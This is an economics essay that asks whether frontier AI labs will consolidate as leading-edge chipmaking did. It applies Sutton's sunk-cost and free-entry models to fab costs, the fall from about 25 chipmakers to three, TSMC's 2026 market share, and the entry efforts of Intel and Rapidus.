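# Will frontier AI development consolidate the way leading-edge chipmaking did?

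## What is being compared, and what decides how many firms an industry can hold?

Leading-edge chipmaking means making computer chips with the most advanced process in volume production at a given time. Frontier AI development means training the most capable AI models. Between about 2002 and 2020, the number of leading-edge chipmakers fell from about 25 to three, while each generation of factories cost more than the one before. The cost of training leading AI models is also rising fast, and some observers expect the number of companies that train them to shrink in the same way.

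Chips are made in factories called fabs. Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node, and node names such as 7nm and 2nm, which once gave the size of a feature on the chip, are now only labels. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper on the economics of the industry, puts the cost of one leading-edge fab in the United States at $10–20 billion or more. In the late 1960s an advanced fab cost a few million dollars. For decades companies such as Intel and IBM both designed and made their chips. Then foundries emerged, which make chips to other companies' designs. A designer that uses a foundry pays per wafer, the silicon disc that carries the chips, and doesn't need its own fab. The number of specialised design companies grew from dozens to thousands, according to ICLE. The fall to three companies happened only among those that make leading-edge chips.

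A frontier lab is a company whose best model is the most capable in the world, or within a stated number of months of it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the computing power, data and skilled people that such a company buys. Engineers measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers use regularities called scaling laws to predict how a model's performance improves as training compute grows, so a larger training run is a less uncertain investment. Data and people are also scarce, and skilled engineers prefer employers who already have the computers. Once the model exists, each use of it costs comparatively little.

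In its simplest form, the comparison is between a new training run and a new fab. Both require a very large payment before the first sale, and that payment grows with each generation. The blogger tmychow concludes in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that fewer firms can afford to stay at the frontier as the cost rises, but this reasoning leaves out how much customers are spending.

"Consolidation" can also mean several things that can happen separately. The number of companies at the frontier can fall. The leader's share of sales can rise while the number of companies stays the same. Intel once held 80–90 percent of the market for computer processors, and its rival AMD rose to 25 percent in the mid-2000s, fell almost to zero by 2015 and then recovered, but neither company left the market. Ownership can also become more concentrated while the companies still look separate. tmychow notes that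 the investment firm Sequoia Capital put money into OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which compete with one another. The comparison with chipmaking is about the number of companies, so "consolidation", used alone, means a fall in the number of independent companies at or near the frontier.

### Costs that do not depend on sales

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, treats training as a fixed cost. In the model, an AI supplier pays once to train, then pays a constant amount for each unit of use. It trains only if the expected margin on all future use covers the training cost.

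Suppose training costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs $1 to serve. A lab's total cost per unit is $11 if it sells 100 million units, $2 at 1 billion, $1.10 at 10 billion, and $1.01 at 100 billion. Cost per unit falls little beyond 10 billion units, so that is roughly the lab's minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which cost per unit is about as low as it can get. If buyers want 40 billion units in all, four labs can operate at that scale. If the cost of training rises to $10 billion, the minimum efficient scale rises to 100 billion units, which is more than total demand.

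A sunk cost is a fixed cost that the firm cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. A lab can rent out the chips in its data centre, so only part of their price is sunk, but the cost of electricity used in a failed training run is entirely sunk. A company deciding whether to enter an industry must count the whole outlay, but once it has paid, it will keep selling as long as revenue covers its running costs.

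### How many firms can enter

Minimum efficient scale roughly indicates how many firms fit into a market, but it leaves out prices, which depend on the number of firms. A small model from the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) covers both prices and the number of firms, and *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001) sets out the algebra.

Buyers spend a total of S on a product, whatever its price. N identical firms, each with a cost of c per unit, choose how much to produce, taking the output of the others as given, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition. A firm that expands gains sales but lowers the price of everything it sells, and it stops expanding when the two effects balance. The price is then cN/(N − 1), and 1/N of that price is margin. Each firm takes in S/N and keeps 1/N of it, so its profit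 before fixed costs is S/N².

Firms go on entering as long as that profit covers the fixed cost of entry, F. Entry stops near the point where S/N² equals F, which gives

N = √(S/F), rounded down.

If S = 100 and F = 4, five firms each take in 20 and keep 4, just enough to cover F. A sixth firm would reduce what each keeps to 2.8, so it stays out. If F rises to 16 and S doesn't change, two firms can each keep 25, but a third would reduce that to 11, so only two remain. If S also rises, to 400, the market can support five firms again.

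| Buyers' spending S | Fixed cost F | S/F | Firms | Price as a multiple of running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 16 | 6.25 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 16 | 25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 10 | 1.11 |

A rising fixed cost therefore reduces the number of firms only if it grows faster than the market. The square root also makes this reduction smaller. An extra firm both divides sales further and lowers the margin, so each firm's profit falls with the square of the number of firms, and S/F has to quadruple before the number doubles. Korinek and Vipra apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast, but that the market is also growing. In 2024 they found it unclear whether fixed costs or the market would grow faster.

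The formula gives a maximum more than a forecast, because mergers or an incumbent's efforts to keep rivals out can leave an industry with fewer than √(S/F) firms. Economists therefore speak of a "bounds approach", and *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews the literature on it. The formula also assumes the same F for every firm, but a follower, meaning a developer that reaches a given capability some months after the leader, may pay much less. It can use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, or it can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Duvall and Ford describe a parallel in telephone service, where regulators made the old monopolies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Entry then required less sunk investment, so the market could hold more firms.

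Real industries fit the basic pattern fairly well. UCLA Anderson Review's *Sunk Costs Work as Barrier to Exit* reports a study in which Marvin Lieberman counted the producers of 31 chemicals in the 1970s and 1980s. Larger markets had more producers, and markets with higher sunk costs had fewer. Once both effects were accounted for, however, products whose sunk costs were high relative to their running costs had more producers than expected, because firms that were losing money stayed to wait for better times. The number of firms can therefore remain above √(S/F) for years after costs have risen.

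Chipmakers and AI labs probably get less of this protection than chemical firms do. A chemical plant can run for decades, but each new chip node or generation of AI models requires new investment, and a company that doesn't make it falls behind the frontier even if it keeps selling its older product. ICLE reports that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has spent 30–50 percent of its revenue on capital investment in most years since 2009.

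### Why price wars leave fewer firms

Cournot competition is fairly gentle. Duvall and Ford allow for harsher or milder rivalry by multiplying profit by a number φ (phi). Each firm then earns φS/N², and entry stops near √(φS/F). Cournot competition is φ = 1, and collusion raises φ. At φ = ¼, the market with S = 100 and F = 4 holds two firms instead of five, just as it would if fixed cost quadrupled. At φ = 0, two firms would undercut each other until price equaled running cost, and neither could recover its fixed cost. Only one firm therefore enters, and it charges the monopoly price. Harsh price competition can thus leave an industry with few firms, contrary to the usual assumption that few firms means weak competition.

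In the mid-1950s, nearly half of British manufacturing industry operated under agreements that restricted competition, many of them on prices. A 1956 law led firms to abandon these agreements, which created something close to an experiment. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 1999) compares these industries with others that had no such agreements, using data from 1958 to 1977. Where technology largely determined fixed costs, the end of the agreements raised the combined market share of the five largest firms by about six percentage points. Margins fell, and some firms that could no longer cover their fixed costs closed or merged. The economist John Kay describes a similar course in American air travel, where deregulation brought a wave of new airlines but eventually left fewer than before.

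How hard firms compete depends partly on capacity. Duvall and Ford cite a theoretical result that firms which must build capacity before competing on price reach the Cournot outcome, though the result does not hold when firms have spare capacity. Firms build both fabs and data centres ahead of demand. On this reasoning, a shortage of computing power protects AI labs from a price war, and a glut would expose them to one.

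There are signs that AI developers have little protection from price competition. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the AI business, describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered running costs. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, finds that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Falling prices squeeze margins only if running costs fall more slowly, so this decline alone does not show that margins have shrunk.

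### When firms choose the fixed cost

So far F has been set by the price of a plant of the necessary size, which firms do not choose. Sutton's main argument concerns industries where firms also choose how much to spend on making their product better, through research for example, or on making it seem better, through advertising. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms decide the amount and cannot get the money back.

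An improvement costs the same to develop whether a thousand people buy the product or a million, so it pays better in a large market. Once the market passes a certain size, each firm gains by outspending its rivals on quality, the rivals have to match it, and the fixed cost of taking part rises for everyone. In the table above, growth in spending from 100 to 400 would make room for ten firms if F stayed at 4. But if the five existing firms respond by raising F to 16, there is still room for only five. Avner Shaked and Sutton had already stated the general result in *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987), writing that in some industries, technology and tastes are such that the industry must be concentrated and "must remain so, no matter how large the economy becomes".

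The formal version adds a stage to the model. Firms enter at a set-up cost κ (kappa), then choose a quality level u, then compete for customers. The total fixed cost is

F(u) = κ + (α/γ)(u^γ − 1),

where basic quality is u = 1 and costs nothing extra, α (alpha) sets the price of an improvement, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly further improvements become more expensive.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, put numbers into this model: κ = 101, α = 300 and γ = 2. Up to a market size of about 1,000, firms spend nothing on quality and the simple formula holds, giving just over three firms at that size. At a market size of 10,000, the simple formula would give nine firms, but with competition in quality the equations give about 2.7 (before rounding). Each firm's fixed cost rises from 101 to roughly 1,400, about fourteenfold, while the market grows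 tenfold. As the market grows further, the number of firms falls slowly towards 2.6.

Between those two market sizes, the price rises by about a tenth while quality triples. This supports Ford and Stern's conclusion that buyers can gain even as the number of firms falls.

The number of firms in a very large market depends on γ. Raising γ from 2 to 8 increases the limit to nearly six firms, because extra spending soon brings little improvement and firms have less reason to keep escalating. Set-up costs also matter. Duvall and Ford show that when κ is smaller than α/γ, concentration rises as the market grows beyond the critical size. When κ is larger, concentration keeps falling, but more slowly than before.

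The evidence mostly favours Sutton. His own book covered twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested his predictions on other data and supported most of them, including the prediction that market growth lowers minimum concentration faster where technology sets the sunk costs. In the British data, Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated in general, but not in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising. *Product Quality and Market Size* compares restaurants and newspapers across American cities. Improving a restaurant's food mostly raises the cost of each meal, and larger cities have a wider range of restaurants, each with a small share of the trade. With newspapers, better quality mostly means higher newsroom costs, which don't depend on circulation, and the average quality of the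 papers is higher in larger cities. Bakker, in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, describes a similar pattern in early cinema, where spending on films escalated while the American market was growing rapidly, and eight companies came to dominate the business internationally.

Chipmaking mixes the two kinds of cost. Physics and equipment prices largely determine what a fab for a given node costs, but companies choose to move to the next node because customers pay for better chips. AI training looks closer to a purely endogenous cost. A training run has no natural size, and labs make runs larger because larger ones have produced better models. The same model also serves programmers, lawyers and translators, so money spent on general capability improves the product in many markets. Where spending does not carry across markets in this way, a small firm can survive by being the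 best at one thing. tmychow doubts that AI labs can survive this way, since the gains from extra computing power have not stayed within particular niches.

If this is right, F depends partly on S in AI. Revenue growth gives labs a reason to spend more on training, so strong revenue growth alone does not imply room for more labs. Labs also commit money before they know what buyers will spend. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of only $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, when many companies were already entering it in the hope of much larger rewards later. Entry depends on the spending (S) that investors expect, and the number of labs can rise or fall with those expectations well before the revenue arrives.

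## How did leading-edge chipmaking shrink from about 25 firms to three?

In 2001 the newest manufacturing process was the 130nm node, and about two dozen companies had it or soon would. By 2020, when the 5nm node entered production, three companies remained at the leading edge. WikiChip's *Technology Node*, an online reference page, lists the companies with a fab at each node for logic chips, which compute, rather than memory chips, which store data. The table shows the number of companies at each node and the last node each company reached.

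| Node | Year | Companies listed | Companies that went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130nm | 2001 | 27 | Analog Devices, Atmel, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, ON Semiconductor, Rohm, Sanyo |
| 90nm | 2003 | 19 | Cypress, Freescale, Infineon, Sharp, SkyWater, Sony |
| 65nm | 2005 | 14 | none |
| 45/40nm | 2007 | 14 | Fujitsu, Renesas, Texas Instruments, Toshiba |
| 32/28nm | 2009 | 10 | HLMC, Panasonic, STMicroelectronics |
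| 22/20nm | 2012 | 6 | IBM |
| 14/12nm | 2014 | 6 | GlobalFoundries, UMC |
| 10nm | 2016 | 3 | none |
| 7nm | 2018 | 5 | none |
| 5nm | 2020 | 4 | none |

Ten of the 27 companies were Japanese, and none of the ten got beyond 28nm. Some companies dropped off the lists by merging. Hitachi and Mitsubishi, for example, combined their chip businesses as Renesas, which continued to 45nm. The increase in the number of companies at 7nm is misleading because it includes GlobalFoundries and the Chinese foundry SMIC. GlobalFoundries, which took over AMD's fabs, skipped 10nm and then cancelled its 7nm process before any customer had used it. SMIC is listed at both 7nm and 5nm but reached them later than the others. For 2020, WikiChip counts only Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

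Published counts differ slightly for both the start and the end of the decline. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) starts with 25 companies in 2002–03. WikiChip lists 27, but two of them, SkyWater and HLMC, opened years after 130nm was new, and excluding them also gives 25. The final number depends on the date. In March 2018, *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (Jones) named four companies driving leading-edge logic. GlobalFoundries dropped out in August, and an early version of Thompson and Spanuth's article, released as a working paper in November, counted three. The 2021 article gives four because its count stops in 2014–16.

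Even one company's position can be hard to establish. The OECD compared Samsung's website with two commercial databases and found three different lists of nodes. The website listed a 7nm process that appeared in neither database. Node names also mean different things at different companies. *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (Wong and Plummer, 2023) reports that Intel's 10nm process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's and Samsung's 7nm processes, so counting firms by node name can place Intel a generation too far back.

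### Fixed costs against market growth

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the decline in the number of firms to costs that grew faster than the chip market. Over 25 years, the investment needed for a leading-edge fab rose 11 percent a year, mostly because of lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on the wafer. When process development is included, costs rose 13 percent a year from 2001 to 2014. The chip market grew only 5 percent a year from 1996 to 2016.

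Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, or rises about 19 percent a year. The measured rates are lower and imply a doubling roughly every six years.

If companies had divided the market equally, each one's share would have grown from 1/25 to 1/4, which Thompson and Spanuth calculate as 14 percent a year. A surviving company could therefore grow 5 percent a year with the market and another 14 percent by taking over the share of companies that left, more than enough to cover a 13 percent rise in fixed costs. They find it "very plausible" that rising costs caused the consolidation, though their calculation shows only that the numbers are consistent with this.

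Intel already had a dominant share, so it could not grow much by absorbing rivals' customers. Over about a decade, its fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to more than 100 percent. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if current trends continued, the market would support only one producer by 2026–32, and they concluded that the trends could not continue.

The same rates can also be used to test the free-entry formula, N = √(S/F), where N is the number of firms, S is buyers' spending and F is the fixed cost of taking part. Thompson and Spanuth do not make this calculation. Over 14 years, growth of 5 percent a year doubles S and growth of 13 percent a year multiplies F by about 5.5, so S/F falls to 36 percent of its starting value. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so the formula gives a drop from 25 firms to 15.

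That is far more than four. A harsher version of the formula, in which margins don't improve as rivals leave and N falls in full proportion to S/F, gives nine. With nine firms left, the average survivor's revenue would have grown exactly as fast as its fixed costs, so the industry shrank well past the point that Thompson and Spanuth's calculation requires. For the square-root formula to give four firms, fixed costs would have had to rise 77-fold, or 36 percent a year. If they had risen at the pace of Rock's law, the formula would still give ten.

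One possible reason is that 25 firms were already more than the market could support. According to Thompson and Spanuth's working paper, a new fab costs $7 billion and developing a new process costs about the same. With a new node every two years, a company that builds one fab per node would spend $7 billion a year on the two together. Leading-edge chips brought in perhaps 30 percent of the industry's $343 billion revenue in 2016, or about $100 billion. Dividing that revenue by the annual spending gives an S/F of about 15, for which the formula predicts just under four firms. Working back to 2002 at the same growth rates gives about six.

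These figures are crude, because they assume the same plant for every firm and the $100 billion has to cover chip design as well as manufacturing. But if they are roughly right, most of the 25 firms could not have recovered the cost of many more nodes even at the start. Those firms could stay for a while because they had already paid for their fabs, like the loss-making chemical producers in Lieberman's study. Some also shared the cost of developing new processes, as IBM did with a group of partner companies.

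### Why the largest producers pulled ahead

The formula also assumes that every firm has the same running costs and share of customers. In chipmaking, a company with more orders tends to have lower costs, which help it win more orders.

Part of the reason is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, breaks down the cost of a transistor in this way:

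cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × area per transistor.

A new node reduces the area per transistor, but early wafers have many defects, so the processing cost is spread over fewer working chips. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips. Each working chip costs $25 if 80 percent of them work, but $40 if only half do. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers, tracing the defects and adjusting the process, so a fab that runs more wafers improves its yield sooner.

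Much of what chipmakers learn is hard to write down or buy. ICLE argues that money alone cannot supply the know-how and coordination that a new node demands. GlobalFoundries is a partial counterexample, since it licensed Samsung's 14nm process and used it to win new customers. But a company that buys a process from a rival still starts later than that rival and depends on the rival's willingness to sell.

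Falling a node behind was expensive. From the mid-1990s to 2014, Intel introduced a new node about every two years, helped by a roadmap that coordinated suppliers across the industry. Flamm reproduces an index of Intel's manufacturing costs in which the cost per transistor falls 25 to 39 percent at each node from 130nm to 14nm. A rival with the same skills but one node behind would have paid a third to two-thirds more per transistor, for chips that were also slower or used more power. Flamm finds some of Intel's figures suspiciously regular, so they may be trend estimates rather than measured averages.

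A company in that position earns less just when it has to finance the next node. Few companies that fell behind in these two decades won a later node, although ICLE stresses that each node is a new race that a laggard can win. Of the companies on WikiChip's lists, only SMIC missed a node and later returned with a working process.

Rising design costs also gave customers a reason to choose the leading foundry. Flamm cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million at 90nm, $170 million at 32/28nm and $270 million at 16/14nm. A design has to suit one foundry's process, and few customers would pay for a second version, so they had to choose a foundry early. The safest choice was one likely to deliver on time and to offer the next node as well.

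Higher design costs also reduced the number of customers. Many designers complained that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 20nm. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node for their graphics chips and stayed at 28nm for five years before moving on. Foundries thus had to recover a larger fixed cost from fewer designs, and losing one big customer could leave a foundry with too little work.

Foundries pooled demand from many designers, so they could bear such costs better than companies that made chips only for themselves. When orders for one kind of chip fell, orders for another could fill the same machines. ICLE considers the resulting concentration more efficient because fewer companies duplicated the same fab and process. By 2015, according to Flamm, foundries held 32 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity.

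The foundry model also made it easier for a company to close its fabs, because it could now buy wafers from a foundry instead of giving up its advanced chips. Its orders then lowered the foundry's costs further, which made it harder for companies that still ran their own fabs to compete. A formula where identical firms each pay F and divide the market equally leaves out these effects, which together probably account for much of the difference between 15 firms and four.

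### Three exits

AMD made its processors in its own fabs in Dresden, Germany. Its *Form 8-K* (2008), a regulatory filing with slides for investors, shows $1.6 billion in cash in June 2008 against $5.5 billion of debt, broadly defined. That October, AMD (2008) announced that it would move the fabs into a new company, later named GlobalFoundries, which it would own jointly with an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government.

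The Abu Dhabi investor agreed to pay $2.1 billion for its stake, including $700 million to AMD itself, and the new company would take on about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt. The investor also promised another $3.6–6.0 billion over five years to upgrade a fab in Dresden and start building one in New York State, and even $3.6 billion was more than twice AMD's cash.

Dirk Meyer, AMD's chief executive, said the company would keep its access to leading-edge technology "without the required capital-intensive investments of semiconductor manufacturing". The investor slides describe future spending on fabs as "optional" and name Texas Instruments, Sony, STMicroelectronics and Freescale among the companies already moving to foundries. AMD's departure moved the cost of the next nodes from a heavily indebted company to a government prepared to wait for a return. It didn't reduce the number of leading-edge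 manufacturers, because the same fabs kept running under a new owner.

IBM made advanced chips mainly for its own large computers and sold spare capacity to others. In October 2014 it agreed to give GlobalFoundries its fabs, engineers and manufacturing patents, and to pay it $1.5 billion to take them. IBM couldn't simply shut the plants because it still needed someone to make its processors by its own special methods (Smith, 2014, *GlobalFoundries Acquires IBM’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Business; IBM Bows Out*). GlobalFoundries became its exclusive supplier of server processors for ten years.

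IBM (2014) told investors that its chip business had world-class technology but had "lacked scale". The business had about $1.4 billion of outside sales in 2013 and lost $0.7 billion before tax. Research, development and engineering, which are largely fixed costs, made up 85–90 percent of its expenses. IBM expected the moves to 14nm and 10nm to require more capacity, new equipment and more development work, and to make good yields harder to achieve.

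IBM did not publish a price for those nodes. For comparison, GlobalFoundries planned to invest about $10 billion in 2014 and 2015, according to Design & Reuse's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES to Acquire IBM's Microelectronics Business*. That was about seven times IBM's outside chip sales for 2013. Smith adds that IBM's own processors could not fill its fabs, and that TSMC and Samsung were winning the valuable contracts because they introduced new nodes first. IBM left chip manufacturing but kept its research division and announced $3 billion of spending on chip research over five years.

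**GlobalFoundries, 2018.** GlobalFoundries had AMD's fabs, IBM's engineers and Abu Dhabi's money, but it left the leading edge in August 2018, when it put its 7nm process "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that fewer designers were moving to the most advanced nodes. The company also separated its custom-chip design business so that the unit could use other foundries at 7nm because, it said, some customers needed more manufacturing scale than GlobalFoundries could provide alone.

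GlobalFoundries' technology chief, Gary Patton, gave a fuller account to Shilov and Cutress (2018), in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*. The company had one leading-edge fab, able to start 60,000 wafers a month. The cost of developing 7nm, spread over so few wafers, would have made its chips too expensive or its margins too thin. Another large fab or an extension, plus one or two more nodes, would have needed $10–15 billion from the company's owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala. That was about two years of GlobalFoundries' sales, which were $6.2 billion in 2017. It is also close to the $14 billion that Thompson and Spanuth's working paper implies for one fab and one new process.

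The company also could not have stopped after 7nm, because customers would have wanted to know that 5nm and 3nm would follow before they committed. Mubadala had already spent well over $20 billion in ten years, and the previous chief executive had never made the business profitable.

Patton denied that technical trouble had caused the decision, but Shilov and Cutress note that the schedule had slipped. GlobalFoundries had planned early production for the start of 2018, but by August it did not expect to complete its customers' first 7nm designs until the fourth quarter. AMD, its main customer, had designed its first 7nm product for TSMC. *And Then There Were Three* (McLellan, 2018) reports that on the day of the announcement, AMD said it would use TSMC's 7nm process for its future processors too. The delay and the shortage of customers are hard to separate as causes of the decision, because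 each tends to lead to the other.

GlobalFoundries was one of the four companies at the leading edge in 2014–16 because its owner accepted losses that a private investor might have refused. The number of leading-edge companies covering their own costs may have fallen to three well before 2018.

### What happened to the companies that left

Most companies that stopped moving to new nodes kept making chips. In 2019, less than 5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity was for nodes below 10nm, according to Wong and Plummer. A single car can use hundreds or thousands of chips, many of which gain little from smaller transistors. Chips that manage power or handle radio signals often need special versions of an older process, and developing those versions takes skill.

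Older fabs also have a cost advantage. Their owners paid off the equipment long ago, and some still use machines more than 20 years old, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong* reports. UMC, one of the last to leave the leading edge, now makes more than 90 percent of the 28nm chips that drive small display panels, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. Texas Instruments has even invested in seven new fabs that use larger wafers. Its *Why 45- to 130-nanometer process nodes matter* explains that car makers and industrial customers need the same parts for decades.

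These companies gave up the higher prices that customers pay for the newest node. In 2019, TSMC was the only dedicated foundry making 7nm chips. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports that TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13 percent from 2014 to 2019. Over the same period, revenue per wafer fell 2 percent at GlobalFoundries, 14 percent at UMC and 19 percent at SMIC.

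## Has the concentration in chipmaking lasted?

The same three companies make leading-edge chips in late 2026 as in 2020. TSMC and Samsung produce chips at the 2nm node, now the leading edge, and Intel makes its own processors with a comparable process called 18A. The number of firms has stopped falling, but TSMC now sells far more than any other foundry.

### The forecast of a single producer

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth projected a single producer by 2026–32, depending on how fast the market grew. On that trend, building one new fab for each node would by then cost as much per year as the whole industry earned. They thought manufacturers would have to break the trend before that happened, by releasing new nodes much more slowly and finding other ways to control costs.

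New nodes now arrive less often. The 5nm node entered production in 2020, and TSMC earned its first revenue from 2nm in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). That is two new nodes, 3nm and 2nm, in about six years, whereas Intel once introduced one every two years. Spreading the cost of a node over three years instead of two cuts the annual cost by a third.

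Thompson and Spanuth argued that customers would leave general-purpose processors for specialised ones, such as the graphics chips that run AI, making further progress in general-purpose processors harder to finance. Customers did buy specialised chips, but TSMC makes many of them on its newest nodes, so the orders helped pay for the leading edge. According to Evertiq, demand for AI servers kept TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm lines fully booked. The ten largest foundries' combined revenue rose 11.5 percent from the first quarter to the second, more than the chip market used to grow in two years. One quarter may not be representative, though, and some customers were buying ahead of need.

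The free-entry formula, N = √(S/F), gives a rough estimate of how many leading-edge firms the market can support now. A fab and a new process together cost about $14 billion in 2017. If that cost kept rising 13 percent a year, it would be about $42 billion in 2026, or $14 billion a year with a new node every three years. Two firms would then need combined leading-edge sales of $56 billion a year, and three would need $126 billion. TSMC's second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion is equivalent to $161 billion a year. Just over a third of that would support two firms, and a little under four-fifths would support three, without counting other manufacturers' sales.

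This test is stricter than the one for 2016 in the previous section, because foundry revenue leaves out what chip designers earn. It is still crude, since a company with TSMC's orders needs several fabs per node. But it gives no reason to expect a single producer soon, though the original calculation might have given such a reason if demand had kept growing at 5 percent a year.

### How far ahead TSMC is

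The formula divides the market equally, but actual market shares are very unequal. Evertiq reproduces 2026 figures from the market research firm TrendForce, which ranks foundries by revenue.

| Foundry | Revenue, first quarter ($ billion) | Revenue, second quarter ($ billion) | Share, first quarter | Share, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 35.9 | 40.2 | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6.5% | 5.9% |
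| SMIC | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| UMC | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.3% | 3.2% |

TSMC's market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TrendForce expected foundry revenue to rise again in the third quarter.

These shares cover all nodes and leave out the chips that Intel makes for itself, so they are a poor direct measure of the leading edge. UMC and GlobalFoundries stopped well short of the leading edge, and SMIC's growth came largely from parts for PCs and notebooks, supporting chips for AI systems, and memory. TSMC and Samsung are the main competitors for outside customers at 3nm and 2nm. If both companies had the same mix of old and new nodes, TSMC would have about 92 percent of their combined leading-edge sales.

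Samsung is still competing and has won significant new orders this year (Farooqui, 2026, *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*). But those orders are reaching production gradually, and its foundry revenue grew only 1.8 percent in the quarter, while TSMC's grew 12.1 percent. The leading edge looks stable if we count its three firms, but by sales it is closer to the single producer in the forecast than that count implies.

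### Intel's attempt to return

TSMC's full order book gives its rivals a chance to win customers. The analyst Ben Bajarin argues in a Chinese news report, 快科技's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑* (2026), that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all struggle to get enough capacity from TSMC for their processors, so it makes sense for them to buy some elsewhere.

Intel is best placed to benefit, because it already runs leading-edge fabs. It has spent about five years trying to build a foundry business, after delays to its own nodes let TSMC move ahead. On 18 November 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer, which Intel has not named, will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel moved 18A-P into risk production in June, making small batches to prove the process before mass production.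 It isn't clear that this customer is the first, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel has not explained how the new deal differs.

Tan also said that 18A's yield had reached 70 percent, but Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, points out that Tan did not say which measure of yield he meant. A 70 percent yield on small test chips would mean much less than the same yield on large AI processors, because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. On the same day, Microsoft agreed to use Intel's packaging technology, which joins several chips into one unit. The deal is useful to Intel, but Microsoft can still have another foundry make the chips.

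Intel mostly pays for its fabs by selling its own processors. In August 2025 the United States government also took a stake of nearly 10 percent in the company, in return for $8.9 billion it had already awarded under subsidy and defence programmes. Intel makes few chips for other companies. It has not disclosed the size of the new order or the revenue it expects, and it is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries, the smallest of which took in $432 million in the second quarter.

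Intel has also had trouble matching its capacity to demand. James (2026) reports in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that it cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of capacity. Intel hopes to win larger orders with its next process, 14A, and one future user of that process plans to run its own factory.

### Rapidus and the Japanese state

Rapidus is trying to enter leading-edge chipmaking as a new company. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022. It licenses its 2nm technology from IBM, which kept its research division when it gave up its fabs, and it has one fab, in Hokkaido.

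The Japanese state pays most of the cost of Rapidus. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, puts public funding at more than ¥2.35 trillion, or about $15 billion. New state capital in June brought the company's funding from share issues to ¥425 billion, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). Even if private investors had provided all of that, it would be less than a fifth of the public total. Japan's economy minister said in October that the government was ready to keep supporting Rapidus until it could cover its own costs.

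Rapidus has made technical progress. Its first 2nm transistors worked in July 2025, and a year later it had a 2nm prototype and 60 potential customers, but no customer had committed to buying in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In November 2026, it was reportedly struggling to combine its transistors into working memory cells (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Every advanced processor contains large numbers of these cells, so a process that can't make them reliably isn't ready for customers.

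On 3 December Rapidus postponed its most valuable products, high-performance 2nm chips for AI data centres, to the year ending March 2029 or later. It had planned to start making them between October 2027 and March 2028, along with standard 2nm chips for uses such as cars and robots. The standard chips are still due then, probably in small volumes. The delay is in the design kit, the set of rules and models that a chip designer needs to prepare a product for a particular foundry. An executive said this was because "customer demands continue to grow", Faisal reports.

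That explanation fits Sutton's account of competition in quality. TSMC and its customers keep raising the standard that an AI chip has to meet, so the cost of entering the market rises while Rapidus is still spending to get in.

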